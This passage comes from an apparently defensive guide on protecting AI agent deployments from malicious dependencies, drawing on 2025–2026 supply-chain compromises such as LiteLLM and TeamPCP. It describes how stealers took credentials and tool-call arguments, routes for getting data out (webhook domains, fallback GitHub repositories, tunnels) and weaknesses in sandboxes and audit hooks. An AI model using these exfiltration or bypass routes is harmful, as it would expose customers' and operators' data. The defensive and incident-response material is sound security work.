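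Okta and Hartman both recommend tying a token to a private key. The agent signs each request with the key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it from another machine. But in Hartman's design the agent generates the key, so the key may sit in the same memory as the malicious package. The package could copy the key and token, sign requests on the agent's machine, or send its own requests through a proxy. The broker therefore has to limit what the agent may request as well as hide the credential.

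Companies already use the proxy design, and Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists examples from Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain. None of these arrangements hides tool-call arguments from the library. A proxy that opens each request to add a credential also becomes another place where the arguments are in plaintext.

### What separate processes protect

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company split up a hosted agent service. At first the agent loop, the session log, the credentials and the code that the model wrote were all in one container, an isolated package of software with its own files. Anthropic then moved code execution into separate containers and put the login tokens for custom tools in a vault. When the model calls one of these tools through MCP, a proxy fetches the token and contacts the outside service, so the agent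 loop never receives the token.

The change also cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might not need.

The loop still routes the model's tool calls, though, so it still receives their arguments. Moving `issue_refund` into an MCP server wouldn't hide the refund agent's arguments either, because the library would still parse the model's reply and forward the arguments to the server. Encrypting the connection would protect the arguments in transit, but the library would already have read them. To keep bank account details from the library, the shop has to keep them out of the model's reply, as the reference does.

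Moving tools out of the orchestration library's process does protect their credentials, their databases and any results they don't return. It also reduces the number of packages that share a process with the arguments. For example, if the refund agent reads PDF receipts, the PDF software and its dependencies can run in a separate process.

Each tool needs its own user account or, better, its own container, not just its own process. Linux generally lets a process read the environment variables of other processes that run under the same account, and the stealer in `agent-framework`, for example, also searched those. The agent's container also shouldn't be able to reach the cloud metadata server, from which several of the 2026 stealers requested access tokens.

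Python tools need separate installations as well. *Idea*, a proposal on the Python developers' forum, notes that startup hooks can let one bad dependency compromise all code in that installation. It suggests that installers should refuse files containing these hooks unless the user has opted in for that package. Until Python changes, two tools that share an installation will both run any malicious startup hooks in it, even if they run as separate processes.

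### Permissions inside Node.js and Python

Node.js has a permission system that can restrict a whole process. According to *Permissions*, in the Node.js 26.14.0 documentation, the `--permission` flag blocks network access, most file access and the starting of other programs. The operator then allows what the program needs with flags such as `--allow-net`. An audit mode reports what the system would have blocked without stopping the program, which helps the operator find the right settings.

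These permissions apply to every package in the process. An agent needs `--allow-net` to contact a model provider, and that flag also gives network access to any malicious package in the agent. The documentation shows how to limit file access to particular folders, but it presents network access as either on or off.

The Node.js documentation describes the permission model as a "seat belt" for trusted code and states that malicious code can bypass it. One known gap is that a restricted process can make another Node.js process under the same user account open its debugging interface. The documentation leaves this problem to the operating system and suggests running the processes under separate accounts.

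Python has no comparable set of permissions. Its nearest equivalent is the audit hook, a function that Python calls when a program takes certain actions, such as importing a module or connecting to a server. According to *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced these hooks, a hook can record the event, stop the operation or end the program. The suggested events include changes to a class, so a hook might detect some kinds of monkey patching.

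Dower did not intend the hooks as a sandbox. Developers' many attempts to build one inside Python had all failed because ordinary programs need the functions that a sandbox would have to block. Importing a module, for instance, requires turning text into running code. Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added with that function. A malicious startup hook also runs before the refund agent's own code can add an audit hook. An administrator can avoid this delay by adding the audit hook from C code before Python starts, but the hook still runs in the process it is meant to watch.

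The shop can use both systems to catch careless code and collect evidence, but it should enforce important limits from outside the process.

### Allowlists that the agent cannot ignore

A destination allowlist names the servers a machine may contact and blocks the rest. Many programs have a setting that sends their web traffic through a proxy, but malicious code can ignore the setting and connect directly. The network therefore has to block direct connections, a lesson Hartman draws from products that control employees' use of cloud services.

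The shop's firewall should therefore block every outgoing connection from the agent's container, including name lookups, except those to the proxy. The proxy compares each destination with the list, which for the reworked agent contains only the model provider, the refund service, the order database and the shop's own trace collector. The payment company no longer needs to be on the list, because the refund service makes the payments.

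A sandbox may not restrict outbound connections by default. Pluto Security found in tests that the sandbox for Anthropic's hosted agents allowed unrestricted outbound access until the customer changed the setting. Even then, the sandbox could reach some Anthropic infrastructure that was not on the customer's allowlist. The shop should try an unlisted address from inside the container and confirm that the connection fails.

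Here is what an enforced allowlist would have done in three of the recorded thefts:

| Case | Where the data went | Effect of the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A new domain that imitated LiteLLM's own | Blocks the transfer |
| `agent-framework`, November 2026 | webhook.site | Blocks the transfer |
| `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 | Postmark, inside ordinary emails | None, because the tool needs Postmark |

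The November stealer sent data to one fixed destination and ignored failures, according to Read. An allowlist would have blocked the theft without interrupting the agent, and the only sign would have been a refused connection in the proxy's log. A refund agent should have very few refused connections, so each one is worth investigating.

The two "blocks" in the table apply only to machines behind the allowlist. Okta thinks the people most exposed in March were probably individual developers who had installed LiteLLM to experiment. Developers' laptops usually have open internet access. The same malware in the shop's test environment could have sent out any credentials it found there.

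Attackers can also prepare a second route for sending out stolen data. SOCRadar describes related malware from the Checkmarx compromise in the same campaign. If it couldn't reach its own server, it used the victim's GitHub token to create a repository in the victim's account and put the data there. A timeline on ramimac.me also lists temporary Cloudflare tunnels among the group's methods. A list of known bad domains would always lag behind such a group. An allowlist blocks the new domains, but it can't block the GitHub route on a build server that needs GitHub.

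Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the service offers, and describes a proxy that also checks whose session a request belongs to. The shop could similarly check who receives its emails. The agent could send a customer reference and the message text to a small mail service, which looks up the address and passes the message to Postmark. A malicious email tool on the agent's side would then have no field for adding an attacker's address. The mail service would have to be simple enough to review, since every message passes through it.

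Hartman also recommends comparing the broker's records with the logs of the services it calls. If the parcel company's log contains a request that never went through the broker, somebody is using the credential elsewhere.

### After the discovery

If the shop learns that its current build contains a malicious package, it should immediately disconnect the affected containers from the network but not stop or delete them. Shutting down a machine erases its memory, and many hosting systems automatically replace a stopped container and discard its files. The shop can move customers to a clean build on new machines. Reinstalling the package on the old machines is risky because malware such as the March stealer leaves a background service behind.

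In *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert about the group behind the March attack, the FBI asks victims to keep the package names and versions, pipeline logs, network logs, a list of possibly exposed credentials and any ransom demands. The shop should also save the container image and its copy of the package file, because the registry may already have deleted the original. It should suspend automatic deletion of traces and chat transcripts before it next runs.

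#### Finding every installation

The refund agent may not be the only place that installed the release. Okta offers a query that looks for the two malicious LiteLLM versions on employees' devices. Such a query finds only packages that are still installed, so it can miss a short build job that left only a log. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts from its users that search the records of GitHub and GitLab build jobs for the malicious versions. Saved images and package caches also need to be searched, because the next rebuild may reinstall the malware from them.

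Finding the package doesn't prove that its code ran or that any data left the machine. *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), by the security vendor CloudSEK, identified more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines that TeamPCP's campaign may have exposed, but CloudSEK cautions that these figures don't show that malicious code ran in every pipeline. The shop should likewise record evidence of installation, execution and outgoing traffic separately for each environment. If the release contained a startup hook, starting Python once was enough to run the malicious code.

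#### Replacing credentials

The FBI advises organisations to replace all pipeline secrets, publishing tokens and cloud credentials accessible during the exposure window. The shop should do this from a clean machine, or the malware may steal the replacements. It also has to revoke each old credential and test that it no longer works. LiteLLM's October break-in began with a key that staff had marked for revocation but never revoked.

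In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug, unrelated to the attack, that could write request headers, including API keys in plain text, into logs and traces. If the malicious package could read the shop's trace archive, any keys in it also need replacing.

Attackers can use a missed credential to harm other companies. Critical Start's *TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Campaigns* reports that TeamPCP used GitHub tokens stolen through Trivy to redirect 35 version tags of Checkmarx's KICS scanner to malicious code.

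#### Working out which arguments were exposed

Next the shop has to work out whose data passed through the package. Say the malicious build started at 09:00 and ran until 15:00. If the shop's 2,000 daily calls are spread evenly over the day:

2,000 × 6 ÷ 24 = 500 calls

With the original design, the shop would have the notes only if it had logged the arguments. Otherwise, someone would have to infer their likely content from the chat transcripts. With the reworked design, the refund service has a list of the references that the agent used. The malicious package could not have edited that list, because the package ran on a different machine from the refund service.

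The exposure extends beyond the 500 calls. Each model request repeats the conversation, so a customer who started chatting at 08:30 and was still chatting at 09:05 is exposed from her first message. A customer who chatted with the agent but never got a refund is also exposed, although she does not appear in the refund records. The shop should therefore list conversations as well as tool calls, along with any stored files or customer memories the agent could open.

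Network logs can narrow the estimate, but only roughly. If the agent sent 150 KB to an unfamiliar server, that could be 100 calls at 1.5 KB each, but because text compresses well, it might be several hundred. A proxy log showing that every attempt to connect to an unfamiliar server failed is much better evidence that the data stayed inside, provided none of the permitted services could have carried it out. Without such evidence, the shop should assume that all 500 calls leaked.

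Analysts can also examine the package to see what it collects, but they can't be sure from the package alone if it could download more code, as the October backdoor in LiteLLM could.

#### Data that nobody can replace

Replacing a key makes the stolen copy useless, but nobody can undo the disclosure of the customer's hospital stay. Even if her sister opens a new bank account, the old number still links the two women.

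Business data has the same problem. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) relays a BleepingComputer report that attackers used credentials from the Trivy compromise to enter Cisco's development environment and copy more than 300 private repositories. Some belonged to customers, including banks and US government agencies. Cisco could stop further copying by revoking the credentials, but the attackers would still have the code they had already copied.

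The FBI says TeamPCP has threatened to publish stolen data, and expects criminals associated with the group to use such data long after a compromise. The shop should therefore tell each customer exactly what leaked. If a customer knows that a stranger may have read about her hospital stay and refund, she is better prepared for a caller who mentions both and claims to be from the shop.

If the shop's telephone staff accept a customer number and the amount of the last refund as proof of identity, they should stop, because the thief now has both. The shop can also cancel every opaque reference that passed through the malicious build and issue new ones, which it could not have done with the account numbers.
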